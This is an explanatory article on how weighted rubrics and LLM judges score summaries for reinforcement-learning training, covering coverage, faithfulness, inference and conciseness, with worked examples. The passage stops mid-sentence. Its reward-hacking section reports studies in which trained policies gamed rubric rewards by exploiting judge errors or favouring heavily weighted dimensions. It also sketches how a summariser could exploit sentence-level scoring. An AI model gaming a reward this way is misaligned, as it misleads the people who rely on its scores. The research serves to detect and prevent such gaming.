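# Weighted Rubrics for Summaries: How the Ranking of Coverage, Faithfulness, Inference and Conciseness Shapes Model Training

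## What is a summary rubric, and how does it train a model?

A summary rubric is a list of criteria for grading a summary, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. The usual criteria are how much of the source the summary covers, whether the source supports its statements, what it infers beyond the source, and how concise it is. Researchers have long used such criteria to compare summarisation systems, and now also use them to train language models. A second model grades the first model's summaries, a formula combines the grades into one number, and training adjusts the first model to raise that number. The weights determine how much each fault lowers the number, so training does little to discourage faults that lower it only slightly.

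If good summaries were good in every respect at once, the weights would hardly matter. Often they are not. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study of posts from the forum site Reddit, print an awkward case. A woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was fourteen, and she worries that trying on dresses will make her cry and that this will offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along to help. She also finds it almost impossible to get her bridal party together. A model wrote two summaries of the post:

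- The fuller one has her doubting whether to try on wedding dresses, and doubting her bridal party's ability to get things done.
- The thin one is a single sentence, in which she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and to give offence to her mother-in-law.

The thin summary is accurate but omits the dresses, the absent mother and the bridal party. The fuller summary mentions both of her troubles but adds that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never wrote. Of seven judges, four chose the fuller summary and three the thin one. The researchers picked this pair from ten on which their judges had disagreed, so the close vote does not show how common such cases are.

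Four terms help to describe the disagreement precisely. Coverage is the share of the source's key facts that the summary contains. A key fact is a piece of information that belongs in a good summary. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, where a claim is one checkable statement. An inference is a claim that the source does not state but that a reader could conclude from it. Conciseness is how little of the summary is redundant or unneeded, so even a ten-word summary is not concise if five of its words are unneeded. A lenient reader takes the word "doubting" in the fuller summary as a fair inference from her anxiety, while a strict reader calls it a hallucination, meaning a claim that the source contradicts or does not support.

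Coverage conflicts with faithfulness because every extra claim could be wrong. If faithfulness were the only measure, the safest summary would be one trivially true sentence. Coverage also conflicts with conciseness. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, attribute this to the limited number of words in a summary, and they demonstrate it by having their model summarise their own abstract. The model wrote four sentences when prompted for coverage but only one when prompted for conciseness, leaving out both the experiments on three pretrained models and the criticism that earlier work had neglected the trade-off. Adding up the scores can hide these conflicts, because a summary with 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for conciseness has the same total as one with the two scores reversed, or one with 0.5 on each.

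### Where the criteria come from

Much of the current wording comes from the instructions Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their labellers, the people they hired to judge summaries. The labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on three axes and on overall quality.

- Coverage: how well the summary covers the important information in the post. A summary missing at least one important piece that a reader needs to understand the situation gets a 4.
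- Accuracy, which is faithfulness under another name: whether the facts in the summary match the post. Any statement, however small, that is absent from the post or contradicts it limits the score to 5, and a substantial one brings it down to 4.
- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own, with clarity mattering more than grammar.

The researchers included no axis for conciseness. They handled length by defining the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

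The researchers used these ratings only to assess finished models. The training signal came from 64,832 comparisons in which a labeller read two summaries of one post and chose the better one. The instructions for these comparisons listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no numerical weights, and the researchers told the labellers that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another. A reward model (a network that learns to predict which summary people will prefer) then learned whatever trade-offs the labellers had made in practice, but nobody can read off how much weight it gives each quality. The summarisers trained against it beat the researchers' supervised baselines on every axis, with the largest gain in coverage.

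*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods, partly on the same Reddit posts, and replaces the human labellers with a language model. The model's prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality almost verbatim from the 2020 instructions, but omits the descriptions of what earns a 1, a 4 or a 7 and the maximum score of 5 for unsupported statements. From these definitions, the model returns one score from 1 to 10, which is used for training.

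Qwen2-72B-Instruct, one of the models He and colleagues used for grading, gave the higher score to the summary people preferred in about 75% of 1,000 test pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 72% of their training comparisons. The samples differ, but the model does not look obviously worse than another human labeller. The agreement figure does not show how the model weighs accuracy against coverage within its single score. To see that, one needs separate grades and explicit weights.

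### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. The model (or person) that applies the rubric is the judge, which some papers call a verifier or grader. The single number computed from the judge's grades is the reward. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, set the scheme out formally, for answers to scientific questions rather than for summaries. Applied to summaries, one round of it goes like this:

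1. The policy reads a source text and writes several different summaries of it.
2. The judge, which does not itself change during training, reads the source, the rubric and one summary, and gives a grade on each criterion. It does the same for every summary in the group.
3. A weighted sum turns each summary's grades into its reward.
4. The training method compares the rewards within the group. It makes summaries like the above-average ones more likely in future and summaries like the below-average ones less likely.

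Then the round starts again with other source texts. In the third step, the reward of summary $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_{ik}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_{ik}$ is the grade, between 0 and 1, that the judge gave summary $i$ on that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a rubric with ten criteria pays no more than a rubric with five. Some rubrics list faults as well as merits. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, the policy earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

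The fourth step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The older method that Stiennon and colleagues used, PPO, needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the average of the group as the expectation. Each summary gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

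where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the summaries of the same source and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage means reinforcement and a negative one means suppression. (Bhattarai and colleagues subtract the average of the other members of the group, leaving out the summary's own reward, which changes little.) A further term in the objective penalises the policy for drifting far from the model it started as.

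Suppose the two wedding summaries form a group, and a judge gives them these invented grades: 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for faithfulness for the fuller one, and 0.25 and 1 for the thin one. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.625, so the thin summary gets an advantage of +1 and the fuller one −1. If coverage counts three times as much as faithfulness, the fuller summary still earns 0.5 but the thin one drops to about 0.44, so the advantages swap. Training then pushes the policy toward the fuller summary instead of the thin one, though only the weights have changed.

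The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, even though the gap between the rewards is half as wide in the second, because the calculation divides by $\sigma$. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a GRPO advantage depends only on how an output compares with the other outputs for the same prompt, and when those outputs barely differ, the division magnifies their differences. This is one reason to use large groups. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* describes groups of 64.

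The policy therefore learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists as its first requirement for a GRPO reward that rewards must vary whenever outputs differ in quality. Likewise, if every summary in a group gets the same grade for faithfulness, that criterion does not affect which summaries score above average, whatever its weight.

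GRPO calculates one advantage for the whole summary and applies it to every token. If a summary covers the source well but contains an invented detail, and its reward is above the group's average, the update reinforces the whole summary, including that detail. Training discourages the detail only over many groups, as summaries without it earn higher rewards than otherwise similar summaries that include it. The size of that difference depends on the weight of faithfulness.

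In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this loop to train a small model to summarise sets of related news articles and scientific abstracts. A larger model extracts topic phrases from the sources and from the summary. One part of the reward combines how well the summary's topics cover the sources' topics with how relevant they are to the sources' topics. Another part rewards staying near a target length, because summaries in early trials ran up to five times that length. The researchers gave the topic part twice the emphasis of the length part. Their relevance measure compares topics but does not check claims, so a false statement on the right subject could still score well.

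*SUMONE* (2026) describes a GRPO-trained summariser for the memory of AI agents, where a summary replaces a long history of work. A second model reconstructs hidden blocks of the history, and a judge grades how much of each block it recovered and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward is the sum of those two grades minus a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the best strategy might be to copy most of the history.

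### Evaluation and reward

The same rubric can be used to compare finished models or to train a new one. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) contains a typical rubric for comparison, which scores news summaries from 0 to 5 on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. If a rubric like this gives faithfulness too little weight, it may rank the models in the wrong order, but anyone who has the separate scores can recalculate the ranking with better weights. When the rubric is used as a reward, it changes the model, which may then write summaries with more unsupported claims. Fixing this requires training again with corrected weights.

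Judge errors also have different effects in evaluation and training. In a large comparison, a judge's small random errors mostly cancel out. Bhattarai and colleagues make a similar point about noise within one reward, where independent errors on separate criteria average out but systematic ones do not. In training, the policy can learn to exploit a systematic error, since any phrasing that earns undeserved credit scores above the group's average and becomes more common. Bhattarai and colleagues observe that most work on judge models uses them only for evaluation, and that using a judge in the training loop makes its reliability and the rubric's design central problems.

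### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. They prove that this holds across all possible randomised policies only when one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it does not show that a particular rubric will fail, because no training run explores anything like the whole set of policies.

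A judge that applies a rubric wrongly can reward a model for answers that don't meet the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge, and had three stronger models regrade the answers. They looked at criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit. In the medical runs, the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the cases, was to pass an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

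A better judge doesn't help with qualities the rubric omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that in clinical consultation, training on a summed rubric raised coverage by five points, while appropriateness fell by twenty-eight points, to less than half of the untrained model's score. The researchers measured appropriateness on criteria they had kept out of training. Two judge models that saw the answers without any rubric both preferred the untrained model, one of them in nearly every pair.

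A model can get worse on a criterion even when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubric scores into their component dimensions and found that some fell steadily while the total rose, because the policy favoured the dimensions the rubric covered most heavily. Their experiments were in chat, science and medicine, and none of these three studies trained a summariser. But the weighted sum works the same way for summaries. At equal weights, a policy that gains 0.2 on coverage and loses 0.1 on faithfulness earns a higher reward.

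## How are coverage, faithfulness and conciseness scored?

A judge can score a summary by counting or by using a scale. When counting, the judge breaks the source and the summary into small pieces, checks each one and calculates percentages. With a scale, the judge reads the whole summary and picks the level whose description fits best. The two methods can give the same summary quite different grades, and both involve choices that favour one criterion over another before anyone sets the weights.

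### Counting facts and claims

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, developed a counting method for news summaries with a language model as the judge. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used a similar one as a reward for writing medical notes. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

1. A person or a model lists the source's key facts. For Song and colleagues, a key fact is a short sentence with one piece of information and at most two or three entities, such as people or places.
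2. The judge splits the summary into claims.
3. The judge checks each claim against the source.
4. The judge takes each key fact in turn, decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary, and notes which sentences carry it.

The scores follow from the third and fourth steps:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary contains}}{\text{all key facts}}$$

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

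$$\text{Conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that carry at least one key fact}}{\text{all sentences in the summary}}$$

Jhaveri and colleagues, who train a model to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes, call coverage "claim recall" and faithfulness "claim precision". GPT-4o extracts the reference claims from each conversation once, before training, so the judge measures every note about that conversation against the same list. The conciseness formula comes from Song and colleagues, who skip the second step and calculate faithfulness as the share of sentences without an error. Both methods accept a claim that the source implies but doesn't state, though judges can disagree about what the source implies.

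Here is an invented example. A newspaper article about a bridge has ten key facts:

1. The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday.
2. Inspectors had found cracks in two supports.
3. The cracks have caused no accidents.
4. Repairs will take six months.
5. Repairs will cost £2 million.
6. The government will pay half the cost.
7. Buses will run through Eastgate.
8. Pedestrians can still cross.
9. Nearby shopkeepers fear losing trade.
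10. The council will hold a public meeting on Thursday.

The article also mentions that the bridge opened in 1931, which is not on the list. A model writes a summary with five sentences and eight claims:

| Sentence | Claims | Claims the article supports | Key facts carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports. | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
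| Repairs will take six months and cost £3 million. | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Buses will run through Eastgate, but pedestrians can still cross. | 2 | 2 | 7, 8 |
| Nearby shopkeepers fear losing trade. | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1 | 1 | none |

Coverage is 6/10, or 0.6. Faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. Conciseness is 4/5, or 0.8, because the last sentence is true but contains no key fact.

The wrong price lowers coverage as well as faithfulness. A reader can't infer a cost of £2 million from a summary that gives £3 million, so the summary misses the fifth key fact. If the price had its own sentence, that sentence would contain no key fact, and conciseness would also drop, to 4/6.

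Li and colleagues, whose training of a small news summariser came up earlier, do without a list of facts and compare topic phrases instead. They convert each phrase into a vector that represents its meaning. If $M_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between topic $i$ of the source and topic $j$ of the summary, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

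where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of topics in the source and the summary. Each source topic thus earns the similarity of its closest match in the summary, and vice versa. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either of them is low. For several source documents, the researchers calculate it for each document separately and take the average, so a marginal document counts as much as a central one.

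Because the measure compares only topics, the wrong repair price would not lower the bridge summary's score. The researchers fix the number of topics in advance, at ten for each news article, five for each scientific abstract and five for each summary. Since a news article has ten topics and its summary only five, some summary topics must be the closest match for several source topics, which favours broad phrases over specific ones.

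### Scales with described levels

The 0 to 5 rubric for news summaries in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* has a description, or anchor, for every level of each criterion. Four of the six levels read roughly as follows:

| Criterion | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No unsupported claims | Minor unsupported details, main facts intact | Several unsupported claims that affect key details | Mostly invented or contradictory |
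| Coverage | All major points | At most one major point missing | Few major points | Most major points missing, or off topic |
| Clarity | Clear and well organised | Slightly awkward or ambiguous | Hard to follow | Incoherent |
| Conciseness | Hardly any redundancy, no filler | Slightly redundant, or a little too long or short | Clearly too wordy or too terse | Extreme length or constant repetition |

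This scale can reflect how serious an error is, but how much it does so depends on the judge. A judge who considers the repair price a minor detail would give the bridge summary a 4 for faithfulness. Another might give it a lower score, because the full description of a 2 includes numbers among the key details. Counting gives 7/8 in either case, and would still give 7/8 if the false claim were that the bridge had collapsed.

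The two methods differ most on conciseness. Suppose the model had written only the first sentence about the bridge. By Song and colleagues' formula, conciseness rises to 1 while coverage falls to 0.2. On the 0 to 5 scale, conciseness falls too, because the rubric penalizes summaries so short that they leave out necessary content. This keeps a policy from earning full marks for conciseness with a fragment, but it also means that one omission can lower two scores. If all four criteria have a weight of a quarter, losing one point out of five on coverage lowers the total score by 0.05. Losing a point on conciseness for the same omission doubles the loss to 0.1. Halving the weight of coverage would leave the conciseness penalty unchanged.

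The paper defines four types of user, each with its own weights for the four scores, which add up to 1. It calculates a weighted sum for each type and averages the four results. Because these are all sums, the result is the same as averaging the four sets of weights first and calculating one weighted sum. A summary that suits every type moderately well can therefore tie with one that suits two types very well and the other two badly.

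A second, "sharpened" version raises each weight to the 16th power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the largest becomes about 99% of the total, so each type of user cares almost entirely about one criterion. The formula then subtracts 0.005 for each unsupported claim, although unsupported claims have already lowered the faithfulness score. Finally, it applies a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.9. A 4 out of 5 on the favoured criterion, or 0.8, comes out close to 0, and a 5 comes out close to 1. The judge's scores are the same in both versions, but for a user who cares most about faithfulness, a 4 on that criterion is a respectable grade only in the first.

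Song and colleagues compared counting with G-Eval, an earlier method in which GPT-4 rates the whole summary on a scale. The two methods correlated about equally well with human scores for faithfulness (0.833 for counting and 0.841 for G-Eval). Counting correlated better for coverage (0.688 versus 0.314) and conciseness (0.505 versus 0.314). It also gave more consistent conciseness scores across three runs of each method.

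The comparison is somewhat unfair to G-Eval. It had no scores for coverage and conciseness, so the researchers substituted its scores for relevance and coherence. FineSurE also received the same human-written lists of key facts that the human scores were based on. But FineSurE still did better after the researchers rewrote G-Eval's prompts for the two criteria and gave G-Eval the key facts, so its advantage probably isn't only due to the set-up.

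### Choices that act as hidden weights

The first such choice is who writes the list of key facts. Suppose another editor thinks the bridge's age matters more than the absence of accidents and lists it instead. The same summary's coverage then rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and its conciseness from 0.8 to 1. When Song and colleagues replaced the human lists with lists written by GPT-4, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.688 to 0.571 for coverage and from 0.505 to 0.438 for conciseness. Faithfulness does not depend on the list.

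The length of the list also matters. With ten key facts, including one more of them in the summary adds 0.1 to coverage. With fifty, it adds only 0.02. A false claim in a summary of eight claims lowers faithfulness by 0.125 in both cases. A designer who makes the list more thorough therefore unintentionally reduces the penalty for each omission relative to the penalty for each false claim.

Jhaveri and colleagues count all key facts equally, so in the bridge example, leaving out the closure lowers the coverage score by 0.1, the same as leaving out the bus route. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) train models to answer medical and scientific questions, and they weight each rubric item by importance. If the closure had a weight of five and every other fact a weight of one, leaving out the closure would lower the coverage score by 5/14, and leaving out the bus route would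 lower it by 1/14.

How finely the judge splits the summary acts as a less obvious weight, and it can change the scores just as much. Song et al. and Ryu et al. both fail a whole sentence for one factual error. Under this rule, the sentence about repairs earns nothing for its correct claim about the six months, and the summary's faithfulness drops from 0.875 to 0.8. The rule becomes harsher as the units get larger. If the model had joined the whole summary into one sentence with semicolons, faithfulness would be 0 and conciseness 1.

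A policy could learn to exploit sentence-by-sentence scoring. It could write short sentences to limit how much an error lowers the faithfulness score, or long ones to raise the conciseness score, since an unneeded detail isn't penalised when it shares a sentence with a key fact. For instance, "Shopkeepers near the bridge, which opened in 1931, fear losing trade" brings the example's conciseness to 1 without removing any information. Counting claims instead of sentences for both criteria would remove most of this incentive, but the judge would have to decide what counts as a claim. In the first sentence about the bridge, one judge might find two claims, and another might treat the order of events as a third.

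Ryu and colleagues tested the effect of unit size by training a model on medical questions twice, with the same weights each time. The reward divided answers into sentences in one run and into larger units, split at line breaks, in the other. With the larger units, the answers were about a third longer and covered slightly more of the rubric, 35.7% against 33.8%. A judge preferred these answers to the untrained model's 37.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for answers from the sentence-based run.

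The conciseness formula can also reward repetition. In the example, a second sentence about the shopkeepers' fears would also carry a key fact, so adding it would raise conciseness from 4/5 to 5/6. To address this, Ryu and colleagues give each rubric item one unit of credit, shared equally among all the sentences that address it. Two sentences that repeat the same point get half a unit each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all items reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer. However, exact duplicates always have the same credit, so a high threshold rejects both even though the answer needs one of them.

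To test the method, the researchers took 40 answers and deleted sentences, starting with those the method had marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they chose which sentences to delete by simply asking the judge which were necessary, coverage fell gradually from the start. This is encouraging, although the same rubric both assigned the credit and measured the loss, so the test would not detect the loss of useful content that the rubric omits.

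### How far judges agree on each criterion

All these formulas rely on the judge's individual decisions being right. Ryu and colleagues needed a judge cheap enough to use throughout training, so they compared five candidates with the majority verdict of three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) on 40 answers to medical questions. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose decisions correlated with the majority verdict at 0.853 on which of two answers was better overall, 0.719 on whether an answer satisfied a rubric item, 0.703 on factual correctness, and only 0.534 on whether a sentence was necessary.

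Four of the five candidates did worst on necessity. The exception, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had the best result on necessity (0.575) but scored only 0.542 on factual correctness. The researchers picked the judge with the highest average, which is reasonable, but someone who cared mainly about conciseness might have picked another. Forty answers is a small sample, and any mistake the frontier models share would count as the correct verdict.

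Based on the squared correlations, the judge's grades share about 49% of their variation with the reference for factual correctness and 29% for necessity. With equal weights, more of the necessity score is therefore the judge's own error. Giving necessity more weight increases the effect of that error as well as the effect of real differences between summaries.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compares a judge of meeting summaries with two human annotators, using 741 individual facts from 30 meetings. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other on coverage, but less well on conciseness and faithfulness.

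| Source | Measure | Coverage | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, news summaries | Correlation with people | 0.688 | 0.833 | 0.505 |
| *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, meeting summaries | Kappa with each of two people | 0.76 and 0.71 | 0.62 and 0.57 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Ryu and colleagues, medical answers | Correlation with stronger models | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.534 |

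The rows use different measures, and Song and colleagues tested faithfulness on a different set of summaries than the other two criteria, so only rough patterns are meaningful. In every row, judges do better on coverage than on conciseness. Faithfulness is the best of the three in one row and the worst in another. The amount of reading may be part of the reason, since a judge must search the whole transcript to check a claim about a meeting, but only a short summary to check coverage.

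Other results on coverage are also fairly good. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), the judge's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three annotators, who correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78. The judge's result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's and should be easier to match. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used three yes-or-no questions about whether the summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. On 522 cases, a GPT-4o judge matched an expert auditor's answers better than ordinary annotators did on almost all measures. Narrow questions like these probably leave less room for disagreement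 than rating coverage from 0 to 5.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports how often model judges err when they check single sentences for faithfulness. A human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figure reached 28.6%. If a judge wrongly fails one faithful sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, then on average a rule that rejects any summary with a failed sentence would reject 41% of perfectly faithful five-sentence summaries, while a score based on the share of sentences that pass would drop by only a tenth.

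The choice of judge can also favour particular writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people and model judges broadly agreed that human-written summaries were more informative and more faithful than those of current models, with smaller differences in coherence and conciseness. But for some combinations of model and criterion, including models' scores for their own summaries reversed the ranking of human and model. This is a reason to be careful about using the same model as both policy and judge.

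Repeating the judgement helps a little. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges assess several times whether the same summaries were consistent with their sources, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Llama 3.1's balanced accuracy was about 59% in a single run and 61% with a majority vote over three runs, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better, but how well any model could replace a person varied greatly between datasets, so a judge that works on news articles needs testing again before it grades other kinds of summaries.

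## When should a summary be rewarded for an inference?

Two careful judges can disagree about whether a source supports a claim because they differ on how far a summary may go beyond what the source states. Anyone who designs a reward has to set that limit. A limit that is too strict trains the policy to leave out useful conclusions, while one that is too lenient rewards the policy for guessing.

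### From restatement to invention

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) quotes part of a dialogue between Greg and Betsy. Greg calls Betsy "honey", says he has to stay after hours, and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy says she can't because she has to work long hours too, and that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which neither of them says.

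| Kind of claim | Example | Basis in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Greg has to stay late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny. | Greg says both things. |
| Entailed conclusion | Nobody has agreed to pick up Johnny. | Greg asks, Betsy refuses, and the excerpt ends there. |
| Likely conclusion | Johnny is their son. | Greg calls Betsy "honey", and they seem to share the kindergarten runs. |
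| Invention | Greg's boss has threatened to fire him. | None |

GPT-4 wrote the claim about the son, and the other examples are illustrations. An entailed conclusion must be true if the source is true, while a likely one could still be wrong. For example, Johnny might be Greg's son from an earlier relationship, or a nephew. But most readers would assume he is their son, and a summary that avoided saying so would read a little oddly.

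Ferracane and colleagues explain why dialogues invite such guesses by citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so they have no reason to mention it. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't know, and may need the information that the speakers left out.

Whether to reward an inference also depends on its subject. The researchers contrast guessing about family ties with concluding that a patient has diabetes because a conversation with a doctor touches on blood sugar. The evidence might be equally strong in both cases, but a wrong diagnosis in a medical record can do far more harm.

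### Strict and permissive definitions

On the strict view, any claim that the source does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) apply the strict view to likely conclusions. If a source describes how a city carried out a public transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy aimed to make the city more sustainable, they count the addition as a hallucination unless the source explicitly states that aim. The guess is plausible, and other documents might confirm it, but a reader would wrongly believe that it came from this source. They also checked summaries of scientific abstracts and found subtle errors, including slightly exaggerated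 findings and hints that two independent findings were linked. A non-expert could easily mistake either for a fair reading.

Strict judges differ on which inferences they accept. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, ask whether the source entails each claim, so they would accept that nobody has agreed to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. *AgenticSum* (2026), on clinical summaries, also uses the word "entailed" but defines it more narrowly. Its judge must reject any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. A judge who applied this literally might reject even the conclusion about Johnny.

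The permissive view is that readers often want conclusions and some kinds of summary are of little use without them. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Augnito, defends this view for clinical notes written from doctor-patient conversations. In its main example, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers but never names a diagnosis. The model's note lists peptic ulcer disease in a section where clinicians expect a diagnosis.

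The researchers ran two judges on notes from 100 conversations. The strict judge had to fail every claim that the conversation did not directly state, and found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The lenient judge could accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would draw, and found 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%, which is much closer to the lenient judge's average, but this doesn't show that they flagged the same claims. The lenient judge could also consult a medical knowledge base and look for support across all sections of the note, so its looser definition of hallucination may not explain the whole difference between the judges.

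Some of the difference between the two judges comes from terminology rather than inference. The researchers list ten claims from the stomach-pain note on which the judges disagreed. Five only substitute an equivalent term, such as "emesis" for vomiting or the generic name lisinopril for the brand name Zestril, so a judge can accept all five and still reject every inference.

The other five go further, and two of them show how a lenient judge can go wrong. The judge accepted that the patient was "in no acute distress" because this is a standard phrase for someone with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist because clinical guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. The plan in a note records what the doctor decided, so adding a referral makes it false even if the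 referral is good advice.

Bao and colleagues take a position in between, with two extra labels for summaries. "Benign" means that the claim is clearly a hallucination, but common sense, world knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept or even welcome it. "Questionable" means that people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. Everything else that the passage fails to support is "unwanted". Applied to Greg and Betsy, the definitions would probably work out like this:

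| Definition | Nobody has agreed to pick up Johnny | Johnny is their son | Greg's boss has threatened to fire him |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | Perhaps rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or benign | Benign or questionable | Unwanted |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Accepted | Accepted, if reasonable | Rejected |

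How hallucination is defined can change which model ranks best. Bao and colleagues had experts label summaries by ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest share of summaries with an unwanted hallucination (49%). When the researchers also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, its share rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. The percentages are high because the researchers chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about, but the change in ranking shows that a strict definition penalises some models much more than others.

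### How often models infer, and how well judges notice

Ferracane and colleagues asked GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, to summarise everyday dialogues from two public collections. Two linguists marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the dialogue or added something without evidence, but were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences. One of the researchers, also a linguist, sorted the marked passages by type and introduced a category, "circumstantial inference", for claims with circumstantial but no direct evidence, such as the one about Johnny.

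About 38% of the two newer models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarise. The newer models made proportionally fewer errors of logic, which leaves a larger share for other types, but that could explain only a small part of the difference. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. The models are now old and one person sorted all the errors, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. Models that understood dialogues better also filled in more of what the speakers had left unsaid.

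Automatic detectors were poor at catching these errors. On summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, four established detectors were 40% to 50% accurate, no better than guessing. When simply asked whether a summary was consistent with the dialogue, ChatGPT was 60% to 62% accurate, compared with 72% to 73% on summaries by older models. The best method gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference, and then asked it to check its answers. With a few worked examples, this method was 70% accurate. It was still poor at locating the errors. About 36% of what it marked matched the linguists' marks, and it found only 31% of what they had marked.

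Better models should improve on these results, but they can't stop people from disagreeing. In Bao and colleagues' study, eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, labelled the summaries independently and then discussed their differences. When the researchers looked only at consistent summaries and unwanted hallucinations, agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they grouped benign cases with consistent ones and treated questionable cases as a third class, agreement fell to 0.58. A judge trained to copy one annotator's verdicts on likely conclusions would therefore often contradict another's.

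More specific categories may help, because a judge can then report what kind of fault it found. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, give a judge of financial summaries ten types of hallucination to choose from. Five of them concern how far a summary goes beyond its source:

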